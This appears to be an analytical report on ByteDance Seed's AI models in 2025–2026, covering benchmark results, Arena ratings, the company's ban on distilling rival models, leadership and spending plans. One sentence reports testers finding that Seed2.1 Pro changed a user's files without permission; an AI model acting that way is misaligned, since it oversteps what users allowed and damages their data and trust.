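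Seed1.8 can also replay part of a long video at a higher frame rate to examine it more closely. This raised its score on Seed's own set of 101 very hard video questions from 6.9 to 18.8. In coding, it was close to its rivals but behind the best of them. It scored 72.9% on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real faults in open-source software, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2%.

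Small leads in these figures deserve little weight because the model card reports some scores inconsistently. It gives Seed1.8's score on GAIA, a test of general assistants, as 87.4 in a table and 93.2 in the text, and its score on a financial search test as both 62.8 and 56.2.

### Seed2.0 on ByteDance's own tests

ByteDance launched Seed2.0 on 14 February 2026, just before the Chinese New Year holiday. Reuters thought the timing was meant to avoid a repeat of the previous year's holiday, when DeepSeek had embarrassed ByteDance, according to The Straits Times' *China’s ByteDance releases Doubao 2.0 AI model for ‘agent era’*. Seed2.0 was the first full generational upgrade of the Doubao models since May 2024, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】字節發布豆包大模型2.0，推理能力達世界頂尖水平*. The series has three general models (Pro, Lite and Mini) and a coding model.

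ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) describes how Seed chose what to improve based on how people used its earlier models. Many users sent screenshots, charts or scanned documents. Business customers mostly wanted information extracted from messy material, and coding made up a much smaller share of their use. Seed therefore concentrated on reading images, following complicated instructions and learning specialised professional knowledge.

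The scores below are ByteDance's own, and higher is better on every test.

| Area and test | Seed2.0 Pro | GPT-5.2 High | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: AIME 2026 | 94.2 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 93.3 |
| Mathematics: IMOAnswerBench | 89.3 | 86.6 | 72.6 | 83.3 |
| Vision: MathVision | 88.8 | 86.8 | 74.3 | 86.1 |
| Vision: BabyVision | 60.6 | 37.4 | 16.2 | 49.7 |
| Coding: SWE-Bench Verified | 76.5 | 80.0 | 80.9 | 76.2 |
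| Coding: SWE-Evo | 8.5 | 12.5 | 27.1 | 8.9 |
| Coding: NL2Repo-Bench | 27.9 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 34.2 |
| Facts: SimpleQA Verified | 36.0 | 36.8 | 48.6 | 72.1 |
| Facts: FactScore | 71.2 | 91.9 | 91.1 | 92.6 |

In mathematics and vision, Seed2.0 Pro matched or beat the best American models of the time. It also reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold. That standard was soon outdated, and Zhu pointed out in December that AI had gone from olympiad gold to solving the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis in little more than a year.

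In coding, Seed2.0 Pro was further behind the leader on longer tasks. It scored within five points of the leader at repairing single faults, but did much worse on SWE-Evo, which requires extended changes to existing software, and NL2Repo-Bench, which requires building a whole software project from a written description. It came last of the four on both.

ByteDance admitted "considerable gaps" with Claude in coding, citing these two tests. It also admitted trailing Gemini in less common knowledge. On SimpleQA, Seed2.0 Pro answered half as many short factual questions correctly as Gemini did. The admission on coding is convincing partly because Seed designed NL2Repo-Bench itself and still published a poor result on it. On tests of agents, Seed also gave each rival the higher of two scores, the one the rival had published and the one from Seed's own trial.

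Other parts of the card are less frank. It describes the model as making "distinctive gains on SWE-Evo", although the model's score was the lowest of the four. It also calls the model's resistance to hallucination (inventing facts) competitive, but on FactScore the model was about 20 points behind every rival in the table. A company would have good reason to worry about using it for legal or medical documents.

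Price was Seed2.0's clearest advantage:

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Seed2.0 Pro | $0.47 | $2.37 |
| GPT-5.2 High | $1.75 | $14.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $5.00 | $25.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $2.00–4.00 | $12.00–18.00 |

ByteDance described its prices as roughly an order of magnitude lower than competitors'. That holds against Claude Opus 4.5, which cost ten to eleven times as much, but GPT-5.2 cost about four times as much for input and six times as much for output.

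Seed2.0 Pro's lower price can partly make up for its weaker results. A job with a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens costs about $0.71 with Seed2.0 Pro and $3.15 with GPT-5.2, so four runs on Seed2.0 Pro cost less than one on GPT-5.2. But repeated attempts help only if someone can tell which one succeeded, which is much easier for code with good tests than for a report full of plausible facts.

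### What an Arena score measures

In the comparison most favourable to ByteDance, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that in March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, led the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0, by 39 Arena points, or 2.7% (Rogelberg, 2026, *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*).

Arena is a public website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If model A has rating R(A) and model B has R(B), the chance that a voter prefers A is, leaving out ties,

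P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400)).

A 39-point lead gives an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.0975)), or 55.6%, so Claude Opus 4.6 would win about 56 of 100 votes against Seed2.0. In May 2023, when the American lead was more than 300 points, the leader would have won about 85.

The 2.7% figure means much less, because Arena ratings have no natural zero and only the differences between them matter. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would cut the percentage gap to about 1.6% without changing any votes.

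Seed2.0 did well on Arena. ByteDance Seed's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) reported that it ranked sixth for text and third for images on 16 February. 字母榜 placed it eighth overall and said it was the only Chinese model in the top ten. ByteDance had worked on the qualities that Arena voters notice. On Seed's own test of Chinese instructions, the model scored 76 for matching a requested tone, up from 61 for the previous generation.

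But voters often can't tell whether a confident answer is true, so a model with Seed2.0's FactScore can still please them. They also tend to judge short exchanges, where small differences in reliability are hard to notice. Those differences matter more in long tasks. If a programming job takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets 99% of steps right succeeds 37% of the time, while one that gets 98% right succeeds 13% of the time. Real agents can catch and repair some of their mistakes, which reduces the effect, but short conversations hardly test that ability either.

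The AI Index therefore supports only the conclusion that, in March 2026, people liked talking to a ByteDance model almost as much as to the best American one. Its summary went further, judging that China appeared to have "nearly erased" the American lead. SWE-Evo and NL2Repo-Bench are better tests of whether the model could do a programmer's work.

### Seed2.1 and later comparisons

Seed kept working on coding after the launch. In late April it upgraded Seed2.0 Lite, which became its first general model to understand video, images, sound and text together. The upgrade helped less with coding, where human raters gave the new version 49.4%, against 57.4% for OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 Mini, according to ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0* page.

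Seed2.1 followed on 23 June in Pro and Turbo versions, aimed mainly at agents and coding. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.1 Officially Released* (2026) describes a new training method. An agent can often do a task either by clicking through a program's windows or by giving a direct command. Seed used reinforcement learning to teach the model which to choose, and this cut the average number of steps per task by 16%.

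Seed also began using the model to develop its successors, a project it calls "Seed for Seed". Agents write training examples, improve the reinforcement learning software and try methods from new research papers. Some of these jobs last for weeks. If the approach works, better coding will speed up all of Seed's other research, so a laboratory behind in coding may fall behind in other areas too.

ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.1* page reports a large improvement on NL2Repo-Bench, from 27.9 for Seed2.0 Pro to 47.0 for Seed2.1 Pro. The new score is slightly above GPT-5.5's 45.1 but well below Claude Opus 4.7's 58.2. The page also lists a debugging score of 35.2 for Seed2.1 Pro, against 44.7 for GPT-5.5. Vision remained its best area, with 73.7 on BabyVision against 55.9 for the nearest rival.

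At the launch, Tan Dai, president of Volcano Engine, said Seed2.1 Pro had become good enough for production work. He described a chip-design test in which it ran for almost 18 hours and went through nine revisions, according to 环球网's *Seedance 2.5将于7月上线,服务具身智能、工业制造等产业场景* (2026). He also named Claude Opus 4.6 as the first model to reach that standard in coding and agents. That model was already leading the Arena rankings in March, so by its own account ByteDance is at least three months behind.

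Seed2.1 did less well in outside testing. 字母榜 reported in August 2026 that it was not near the top of the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57.1, 2.7 points below Claude Fable 5. Two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, scored above 50. 字母榜 gave no score for Seed2.1, so the size of the gap is unclear.

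It also cited a Chinese testing community, 晓天衡宇, which gave Seed2.1 Pro 67.00 on SWE-Multilingual, a test of repairing software in several programming languages. Claude Fable 5 scored 88.85. ByteDance had reported 71.7 on a test of the same name for the older Seed2.0 Pro. The newer model is unlikely to be worse, so the two testers probably ran the models with different supporting software or settings. Such differences can change a score by four or five points, but they are less likely to explain the gap of almost 22 points between Seed2.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.

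When the same testers asked Seed2.1 Pro to build a version of Super Mario, the main character couldn't jump. The model also changed a user's files without permission. These are anecdotes, and testers can find such failures in any model, but they fit the low scores on long coding tasks.

In another August test, the programming community OSCHINA compared six leading models. Doubao came first for understanding Chinese, with 9.8 out of 10, and last for reasoning and mathematics (8.2), coding (7.8) and correcting factual errors (8.0). The mathematics result is surprising given Seed2.0's competition scores. Doubao was also the fastest of the six, responding in half a second, so OSCHINA may have tested a quick mode that does little reasoning. If so, the results are a better guide to what ordinary users get than to what Seed's best model can do.

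Published comparisons with Alibaba's Qwen are vaguer. In September, The Straits Times carried a Bloomberg report that ByteDance lagged domestic rivals such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, but the report gave no scores. In a November commentary for 钛媒体, *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图*, 字母AI judged Seed clearly behind Moonshot and Zhipu in coding and agents. 字母AI is probably a sister outlet of 字母榜, so the two outlets aren't fully independent.

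All these comparisons are of Seed2.1 or earlier models. Seed2.1 was still the newest general language model on ByteDance Seed's website after the video model Seedance 2.5 came out at the end of July. In his December speech, Zhu said that ByteDance was not at the front and that its gap with the frontier labs was still fairly large. This is the strongest evidence that the outside critics were broadly right, since he had good reason to defend Seed's work.

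### Why video went better than coding

ByteDance leads in video generation with its Seedance models. Seedance 2.0 appeared on 12 February 2026, two days before Seed2.0, and spread quickly on Chinese social media. Elon Musk was among those who praised it abroad. 字母榜 reported that Seedance led Artificial Analysis's text-to-video ranking with 1,225 points, ahead of Google's Veo, and Bloomberg described it as the usual choice of independent film studios. By November, half of Seedance's revenue came from outside China, according to 钛媒体.

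Seedance 2.5 doubled the maximum clip length from 15 seconds to 30 and accepted up to 50 reference images, videos and sounds. In a hands-on test, 钛媒体's *Seedance2.5来了，字节能打败自己吗？* found it steadier than its predecessor but still weak on detail.

The Artificial Analysis video ranking also depends on people choosing between two results. This measures video fairly well, because clips are usually meant to please viewers. But a program that looks good may still fail when run. Some of the contrast between Seedance and Seed2.1 may therefore come from what testers can see.

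字母榜 blames the rest of the gap between coding and video on the commercial deadlines that most of Seed works to. But Seedance, the video model, leads even though it is among Seed's most commercial products. Commercial pressure therefore can't be the main reason for the gap, though it may still slow Seed down.

Explaining it by a general chip shortage has the same problem, because video models also need a lot of computing power. A lack of researchers is an unconvincing explanation too, since 字母榜 counted only 391 authors on DeepSeek's papers, about 40% of Seed's total.

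The team's experience explains more of Seedance's performance. The PixelDance team had already worked on keeping figures from losing their shape as they move, and Seedance grew out of that work. Zeng Yan, who led its pre-training, had been at ByteDance since 2021. Seedance 2.0 also had a simple and effective design. One network generates picture and sound together, so they match from the start. It uses diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a clip appears.

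ByteDance started late in coding. Zhu said that AI had improved at coding faster than ByteDance expected, and that the frontier labs got more high-value data from their users. Seed's own usage figures support him. Coding was a small part of what its business customers did, and the programmers who used its tools mostly asked for help with web pages and bug fixes. Seed therefore saw fewer of the long engineering jobs on which its models did badly. The models' weakness also contributed to this pattern, because programmers with difficult work will choose a better model.

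ByteDance could also rank higher in video than in coding because it faces less competition in video, even if its researchers were equally good at both. Every leading laboratory wants to be the best at coding, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that his company would not make video generators because they had nothing to do with the upper limit of intelligence. ByteDance also refuses to train on rivals' models, which may lower its coding rank somewhat.

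If Liang Wenfeng is right, Seedance's success will do little for Seed's language models. Zeng's team has begun to test this. In November 2026 it released Cola2, an experimental language model that uses methods from video generation. It first uses diffusion to produce a compressed outline of the meaning, and a decoder then turns the outline into words. Each point in the outline stands for two tokens on average. Because attention compares every position with every other, halving the length cuts the computation it needs to about a quarter.

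The team trained Cola2 on about 346 billion tokens, and it averaged 60.1% on eight tests. On two of them, it beat Llama-3-8B, a small model that Meta trained on at least 43 times as much text. That is a promising use of data, but Llama-3-8B dates from 2024, and nobody has shown that the method works in a model as large as Seed2.1.

### How much of this reflects on Wu

Outsiders can use the five releases to check whether Seed caught up during Wu's first sixteen months. The next table shows how many points Seed led or trailed the best rival by in ByteDance's own comparisons.

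| Test | Seed1.8 (December 2025) | Seed2.0 Pro (February 2026) | Seed2.1 Pro (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME (mathematics) | −6.0 | +0.5 | −4.0 |
| SuperGPQA (specialist knowledge) | −10.5 | −5.1 | −5.8 |
| ERQA (spatial reasoning from images) | −11.7 | −2.0 | +1.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | −4.3 | −4.4 | not reported |
| Terminal Bench (command-line tasks) | −9.0 | −6.6 | −2.8 |
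| NL2Repo-Bench (whole projects) | not reported | −21.4 | −11.2 |

Seed closed much of the gap with its rivals in vision and in several coding tests. In mathematics it caught up, then fell behind again. On SWE-Bench Verified, Seed gained 3.6 points in two months while its best rival gained 3.7, so the gap between them barely changed.

The table somewhat overstates ByteDance's standing. Terminal Bench moved to a new version before Seed2.1, and Seed changed some tests to suit its own systems. Its reports also give Gemini 3 Pro two different scores on SuperGPQA, 75.3 and 73.8, so a change of a point or two may mean nothing. More importantly, the table compares Seed's models with the rivals available when Seed ran its tests. By August, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 had advanced the state of the art again.

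Judging how much credit Wu deserves also requires guessing when he could have influenced each model. If Zhang Chi's figure of six months is right, training for Seed2.0 began around August 2025, half a year after Wu joined, so he had time to affect its data and design. But Zhu did not report to Wu until about October, so Wu had full authority over Seed2.0 for only its last four months. Seed2.1 is the first major release for which he probably controlled almost the whole process.

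The effect of his reorganisation is even harder to see. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) reported the new departments on 20 August, two months after Seed2.1 came out, so Seed2.1 can't show whether merging the data and reinforcement learning teams was a good idea. Zhu said in December that the pre-training loss of Seed's internal models had fallen quickly during 2026, but outsiders can't check this until Seed releases one of them.

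Seedance is even weaker evidence for or against Wu. Team Seedance's *Seedance 2.0* (2026) credits the team and 170 named people. One Seed insider told 字母AI that Zeng was Seedance's real leader and made the technical decisions. In late 2025, Wu reportedly backed her plan for a larger model. Seedance 2.0 came out two or three months later, which is very little time to train and finish such a large model, so the plan may have been for a later version. If so, the one decision linked to Wu by name didn't produce the model that made Seedance famous.

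The scores don't show how Seed would have done in 2025 under a different head. Another leader might have kept pace with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding, or might not have matched Seed's gains in mathematics and vision. Seed's language models improved too much under Wu for his tenure to count as a plain failure, but they had not caught up with the frontier within sixteen months of his hiring. Seed's next large model will be a fairer test of his leadership, because he has now had authority over both pre-training and post-training for more than a year.

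## ByteDance's refusal to train on rivals' models

In July 2026, about a month after Seed2.1 came out, Zhang Yiming told a meeting of all Seed staff that the department would not use distillation to catch up with its rivals, even if it fell behind for a time. He had rarely spoken at such meetings. DoNews, summarising a report in The Information, wrote that other leaders had been explaining the policy when Zhang joined in. He said ByteDance should give up some short-term gains for longer-term goals, but he didn't specify those goals. Wu also attended, but the accounts of the meeting don't quote him.

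Zhang had reportedly put it more bluntly on other occasions: "We can accept being temporarily behind, but do not distill" (from the Chinese outlet Guixingren, as translated in Pekingnology's *ByteDance's Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern*). His statement was about Seed. The Information did not describe a companywide ban on every form of distillation, as TechNode's *Zhang Yiming says ByteDance's Seed team won't rely on AI distillation* (2026) notes. Seed still allows one form.

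### How distillation works

Distillation trains a weaker model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. Engineers write or collect many prompts, send them to the teacher and store its answers, along with its reasoning if they can see it. They discard answers that are wrong or badly formatted, then train the student on the rest. This training uses the same loss as pre-training, which raises the probability the student gives to each token the teacher wrote. After enough examples, the student also starts to answer new prompts the way the teacher would.

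Learning from a teacher model greatly reduces the number of attempts needed to find a correct solution. Suppose a student model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts and its teacher solves it half the time. Reinforcement learning would need about 1,000 attempts by the student to find one success to reward, while the teacher would supply a worked solution in about two.

A different form of distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. If q(v) is the probability that the teacher gives to token v and p(v) is the student's, training reduces

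Σ q(v) log( q(v) / p(v) ),

summed over the whole vocabulary. Take the sentence "The capital of Australia is". The teacher might give "Canberra" 90%, "Sydney" 8% and "Melbourne" 2%. A student trained on one written answer sees only the word "Canberra", but a student trained on the probabilities also learns which mistakes are tempting, and by how much. This needs access to the teacher's full probabilities, which companies selling closed models generally don't provide, and it is simplest when both models split text into the same tokens. A laboratory that wants to learn from a closed model therefore usually works from its text. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, it can do either.

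Laboratories also make synthetic data with their own models, keeping only the answers that pass a check. Google made the smallest Gemini models by distilling larger ones. According to Pekingnology, Seed's researchers are allowed to use their own models in these ways, but not to use a competitor's model, closed or open, as the teacher.

### The rule since 2023

In early 2023, some ByteDance engineers used text from OpenAI's GPT models in research on a small model. That April, the company introduced checks on the use of GPT's API, the interface through which programs call the model. The model team also banned GPT-generated text from its training data, a narrower rule than the company's later one. ByteDance later sampled its own models' answers and measured how closely they resembled GPT's, partly to catch data annotators who had secretly used GPT to write or label training examples.

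These details come from anonymous insiders who spoke to Guixingren in 2026. Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026) repeats the 2023 date but takes it from Pekingnology, so it isn't independent confirmation. There is better evidence from December 2023, when The Verge reported that ByteDance had secretly used OpenAI's technology at almost every stage of developing its own model. According to Caixin's *ByteDance Rebuts Claims It Violated OpenAI Terms of Use* (2023), ByteDance replied that it had introduced safeguards that April. The company had a reason to say this, but it did so more than two years before distillation became a dispute between governments.

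The company also admitted using GPT-generated data to annotate its model early on, and said it had removed the data around mid-2023. OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account while it investigated, although an OpenAI spokesperson called ByteDance's use "minimal", according to TechNode's *OpenAI suspends ByteDance's access to ChatGPT after it reportedly violates usage terms* (2023). The Verge's sources said ByteDance was still using GPT to evaluate the model behind Doubao, and one thought the company mainly wanted to avoid getting caught, according to a copy of The Verge's article on techyes (2023).

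ByteDance banned GPT text in April but, by its own account, took some months to remove it. The original ban is also weak evidence of Zhang's views on research, because the supplier's terms already forbade customers from using its outputs to build rival models. Refusing to learn from a model that anyone may download is a much stronger position. Seed wrote an explicit rule against distilling open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, only after the July 2026 meeting.

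Seed enforces the ban by looking for unusual API traffic and filtering out data generated by open models, according to the business newspaper Yicai in *张一鸣定调坚持自研后，字节开了一场全员会* (2026). Monitoring traffic can catch a researcher who sends 100,000 reasoning problems to a rival's service, but Seed also needs the filters because a researcher who runs Kimi K3 on ByteDance's own chips makes no outside calls. The filters can't be perfect either, because the web now contains a lot of text written by chatbots, and any laboratory that trains on web pages picks some of it up.

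### Zhu's two arguments

Zhu Wenjia gave ByteDance's fullest public defence of the policy on 3 December 2026, at a prize ceremony for young researchers. In the speech, which IT之家 printed, he conceded that distillation is the easiest way to release a strong model within a few months. But he argued that distillation will become less valuable and that it damages laboratories that rely on it.

Zhu expects training on another model's output to become less useful. The most useful thing a student model can copy is its teacher's written reasoning, and he expects that reasoning to become harder to read as models do more of their thinking in latent space, meaning in the numbers passed between layers instead of in words. The reasoning that remains visible may look strange, and a student will learn less from it. He therefore expects progress to slow at laboratories that depend on such data.

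ByteDance is working on models of this kind. In the same speech, Zhu described Recycler, a design from late 2025 that feeds a token's internal state back into the network so that the model loses less information when it turns thoughts into words. This work gives him some grounds for thinking that reasoning will no longer be visible.

American companies have meanwhile made their models' reasoning harder to obtain. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic estimated in October that new protections had cut the data taken by unauthorised distillers by 90% to 99%. The Hong Kong technology site Unwire.hk, which gives these figures in *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾* (2026), also relays a Chinese researcher's remark to 36Kr that useful data which once took one attempt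 may now take ten, which fits the lower end of Anthropic's estimate. The companies' figures are self-reported, but they support Zhu's conclusion more readily than his own reasoning does.

The prediction has two weak points. It hardly applies to open-weight models, because a laboratory that downloads one can read its internal numbers as well as its words. And a company that expects distillation to lose its value soon could decide to do as much of it as possible now. Zhu needs his other argument, which he called the more important one, to rule out that response.

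Researchers improve pre-training by changing something, such as the data mixture, and checking whether the finished model gets better. But if they add several trillion tokens of good distilled data in post-training, Zhu said, the model improves sharply regardless of how it was pre-trained. The team can then no longer tell whether its pre-training was good or which decision produced the result. Without that knowledge, it never develops a complete method of its own, and so has little basis for inventing anything.

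An invented example shows the effect. A laboratory trains two base models, A and B, and B uses a better mixture of data. It gives both the same post-training and tests them on 500 questions:

| | Model A | Model B | Gap | Typical chance variation in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training on the laboratory's own data | 45% | 55% | 10 points | About 3 points |
| The same, with distilled data added | 74% | 75% | 1 point | About 3 points |

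In the first test, the gap is more than three times what chance would typically produce, so the researchers learn that B's data mixture works. They learn nothing from the second test, where they would need about 15,000 questions to detect a one-point difference with reasonable confidence. If A was cheaper, they may well choose A's recipe for the next, much larger model. The difference between A and B could later reappear on problems that the teacher's answers didn't cover.

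This is a good argument, but it shows only that distillation makes research harder to interpret, not that it makes research impossible. A careful laboratory could measure the pre-training loss, or train a second copy of each base model without the distilled data. But these checks take computing power, and loss is an imperfect predictor of how well a finished model will perform. A team with a release date may also stop running them once the distilled version scores well. Large amounts of a rival's data would also have undone some of the benefit of Wu's work to unify Seed's data and code.

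Writers sympathetic to ByteDance have added weaker arguments. 雷峰网 cites research from 2024 showing that models trained repeatedly on AI-generated text lose rare knowledge, but that is a risk with any synthetic data, including the kind Seed permits. It also claims that a student model inherits its teacher's way of splitting text into tokens, but a student trained on written answers can keep its own vocabulary. Its warning that students pick up the teacher's tone and habits of refusal is more convincing.

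### What the refusal may have cost

Many people inside Seed were not persuaded. Pekingnology, following Guixingren, describes three major debates. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, some researchers wanted to add answers from closed American models to Seed's training data. They proposed this as a supplement to Seed's own pre-training, not a replacement for it, but management refused.

The question of distillation came up again around the end of 2025, when American laboratories were installing Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which ByteDance could not buy. This strengthened the case for distillation, because a laboratory with fewer chips has less room for failed experiments, and a stronger model's outputs would show which approaches had already worked. More people at Seed supported the idea, but management again did not approve it.

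Kimi K3 caused the fiercest argument, because Moonshot was much smaller than ByteDance. Seed's researchers proposed distilling only open-weight models as a compromise, but Zhang rejected this too. ByteDance could have run these models on its own servers without creating false accounts and, depending on the licence, with less legal risk.

ByteDance staff see the refusal as one reason the company's language models trail those of other Chinese laboratories, according to DoNews. 雷峰网 reported that Seed2.1 Pro ranked 21st in Artificial Analysis's ranking in August 2026, while Kimi K3 was second.

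It is disputed how much of that gap distillation explains. According to 經濟通's summary of a Reuters report, an American official said Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Seed's own results favour the second view. Training on a stronger model's reasoning should help in mathematics at least as much as in coding, yet Seed2.0 matched the best American models in mathematics without it and did badly on long coding tasks. The refusal probably set Seed back somewhat, but something else must explain why Seed2.0 did better in mathematics than in coding.

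Zhu acknowledged that the policy was risky. He told the young researchers that if ByteDance fell behind or failed to take the lead, it could end up in a very weak position or suffer serious consequences.

### Why ByteDance refuses

The Information, citing people close to the company, reported that ByteDance's long dispute with the American government over TikTok was one reason for the decision. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had warned that Chinese companies could face financial sanctions or be put on trade blacklists, according to the Reuters story in The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation, The Paper reports*.

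At a company-wide meeting the next day, 6 August, Liang Rubo called the claim that outside pressure lay behind the policy a wild guess. He said the real reason was that ByteDance wanted its team to delay gratification and build a sound technical foundation, which was essential for reaching artificial general intelligence in the long run. 东方财富网's *直面大语言模型被海外SOTA拉开差距* (2026) prints his words and his admission that the gap between ByteDance's language models and the leading foreign ones had widened in the first half of the year. Guixingren's sources likewise gave TikTok "almost zero" weight as a reason for the policy.

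Some retellings put the two sides further apart than the original report does. The Information, as quoted by Pekingnology, gave TikTok as "one reason" for Zhang's decision, while IT之家's *字节跳动 CEO 梁汝波称坚持自研大语言模型、接受短期落后* (2026) describes it as a large influence. Liang denied that outside pressure explained the policy, but he would have had good reason to deny it even if it were partly true.

The date of the first ban, well before the threats of sanctions, supports Liang's account less than its supporters suggest. ByteDance was already in trouble in Washington in the spring of 2023, when Congress questioned TikTok's chief executive, and OpenAI's terms were reason enough for a ban on GPT data.

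Zhang's rejection of the open-weight compromise is better evidence of a technical motive, because a company worried only about lawyers and regulators would have been tempted to accept it. But the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's latest model to train Kimi K3, so a model distilled from K3 could have indirectly drawn the same complaint. The technical motive looks stronger, but nothing in the record rules out a legal or regulatory one.

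### The American accusations

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). ByteDance is not among them, and Anthropic hadn't accused it either.

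The Next Web's *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* overstates the case by calling ByteDance the only major Chinese laboratory that Anthropic has not accused, since the companies Anthropic reportedly named don't include Tencent or Baidu. The lack of an accusation also doesn't prove that Seed's data is free of rival models' outputs. Still, American officials, who had examined Chinese laboratories closely and did not particularly favor ByteDance, published nothing that contradicts the account ByteDance has given of itself since 2023.

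China's government has defended distillation, the practice that Zhang forbids. The day after the advisory, its Commerce Ministry called it a neutral method used by model companies everywhere, including American ones, according to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). Reuters also found documents indicating that Beijing encourages distillation as a way to cut costs. ByteDance was therefore not simply following government policy.

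### Where Wu stands

Almost everything known about the decision concerns Zhang. He rejected the open-weight compromise and spoke at the July meeting. Liang and Zhu defended the policy afterwards. No account quotes Wu on distillation or records which side he took in Seed's debates. The original ban came 22 months before Wu joined, and the debate over R1 also began before then.

Wu was running Seed during the later two debates, so he must at least have had to carry out the decision. He may have agreed with Zhang from the start, or he may equally have asked for an exception and been refused. Either way, his record at Seed should be judged with the ban in mind, because he was competing with laboratories that may have used a method Zhang had forbidden.

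## Spending, model size and the date set for catching up

In January 2026 ByteDance's leaders wanted their language models to be among the industry's best. Over the following months they planned a far larger model and a capital budget well above those of other Chinese internet companies. Those plans largely determine how much computing power Wu has. By November the leaders expected that catching up with the leading American laboratories would take until at least 2029.

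### How the goal moved during 2026

At a company-wide meeting in late January, Liang made "Scaling New Heights" the theme of the year and called Doubao and Dola the summit. *ByteDance CEO Says the Company's Primary Focus is Doubao/Dola AI* (Sun, 2026) reported that Liang placed ByteDance's foundation models in the top tier in China and its image and video models in the top tier worldwide. He admitted that Doubao still trailed the best foreign products. He said that, above all, ByteDance's models had to reach the forefront of the industry.

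Liang also explained that he was in a hurry because he thought companies had less time to win each new market. Companies fought over the personal computer for more than a decade, but only four years after the iPhone's launch in 2007 it was clear that Apple and Android had won the mobile market. If the contest over AI began with ChatGPT in late 2022 and lasts about as long as the one over phones, it will be decided around the end of 2026.

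By July the tone had changed. At the Seed staff meeting where he ruled out distillation and accepted falling behind for a time, Zhang said that training large models was hard and that the team shouldn't be too anxious, according to the Chinese outlet LatePost (陈 and 高, 2026, *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型，张一鸣：不蒸馏、别被Coding这种短期热点影响*). He still wanted Seed's models to reach the world's top tier. He agreed that coding was a key area and wanted Volcano Engine, Doubao and the office software Feishu to pool their resources for it, but he warned Seed not to base every decision on coding.

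On 6 August Liang told the whole company that Doubao was still competitive and Seedance was at the technological frontier, but that its language models had fallen further behind the leading overseas ones. Caixin's *ByteDance Accepts AI Gap, Sticks With In-House Models* (2026) reported his remarks, citing people familiar with the meeting.

In November, Zhang told ByteDance's AI staff that the company could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic but would catch up in "2029 or 2030 at the earliest", according to a report by The Paper that Yicai carried. Some retellings omit "at the earliest". City News Service's *ByteDance Poised to Release AI Agent Beyond Mobile Assistant* (2026), for example, gives 2029 or 2030 as the time when ByteDance will catch up, though Zhang did not promise to do so by then.

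Liang's goal and Zhang's estimate set slightly different targets. A model could be at "the forefront of the industry" by leading in China, while matching OpenAI and Anthropic is much harder. By August, other Chinese laboratories had better language models too, so Seed had reached neither target. Zhang's date is hard to reconcile with Liang's argument that openings are short, which would make 2029 too late. Zhu took a different view of the timing in his December speech, saying that the development of artificial general intelligence was still in its prologue.

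### The plan for a model of more than 5 trillion parameters

陈 and 高 reported on the day of Liang's August speech that ByteDance was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters. That would be about twice the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion, or Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion. The plan was at an early stage, and ByteDance might never release the model.

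Xiang Liang was to lead the work with Shen Ke, who is in charge of pre-training data for language models. Both came from the side of ByteDance that builds search, advertising and recommendation systems. Many of Seed's teams had spent the first half of the year asking why they had fallen behind, and the plan came partly from that. ByteDance would try to pass its rivals with one large jump in model size instead of chasing them at the current size. A person close to Seed said the plan was "like a gamble".

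A day later, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance was already pre-training a model with as many as 10 trillion parameters, according to Reuters' *ByteDance targets mega AI model that could match Mythos scale, FT reports* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and ByteDance did not immediately respond.

The two reports appeared a day apart, so the plan is unlikely to have gone from discussion to full training in that time. The Financial Times's sources may have been describing trial runs, which laboratories use to test a design before committing to it, or ByteDance may have started one model while still debating another. On 20 August, TechNode still described the 5-trillion plan as early. In November, Yicai repeated the 10-trillion figure but attributed it to foreign media and added no evidence of its own.

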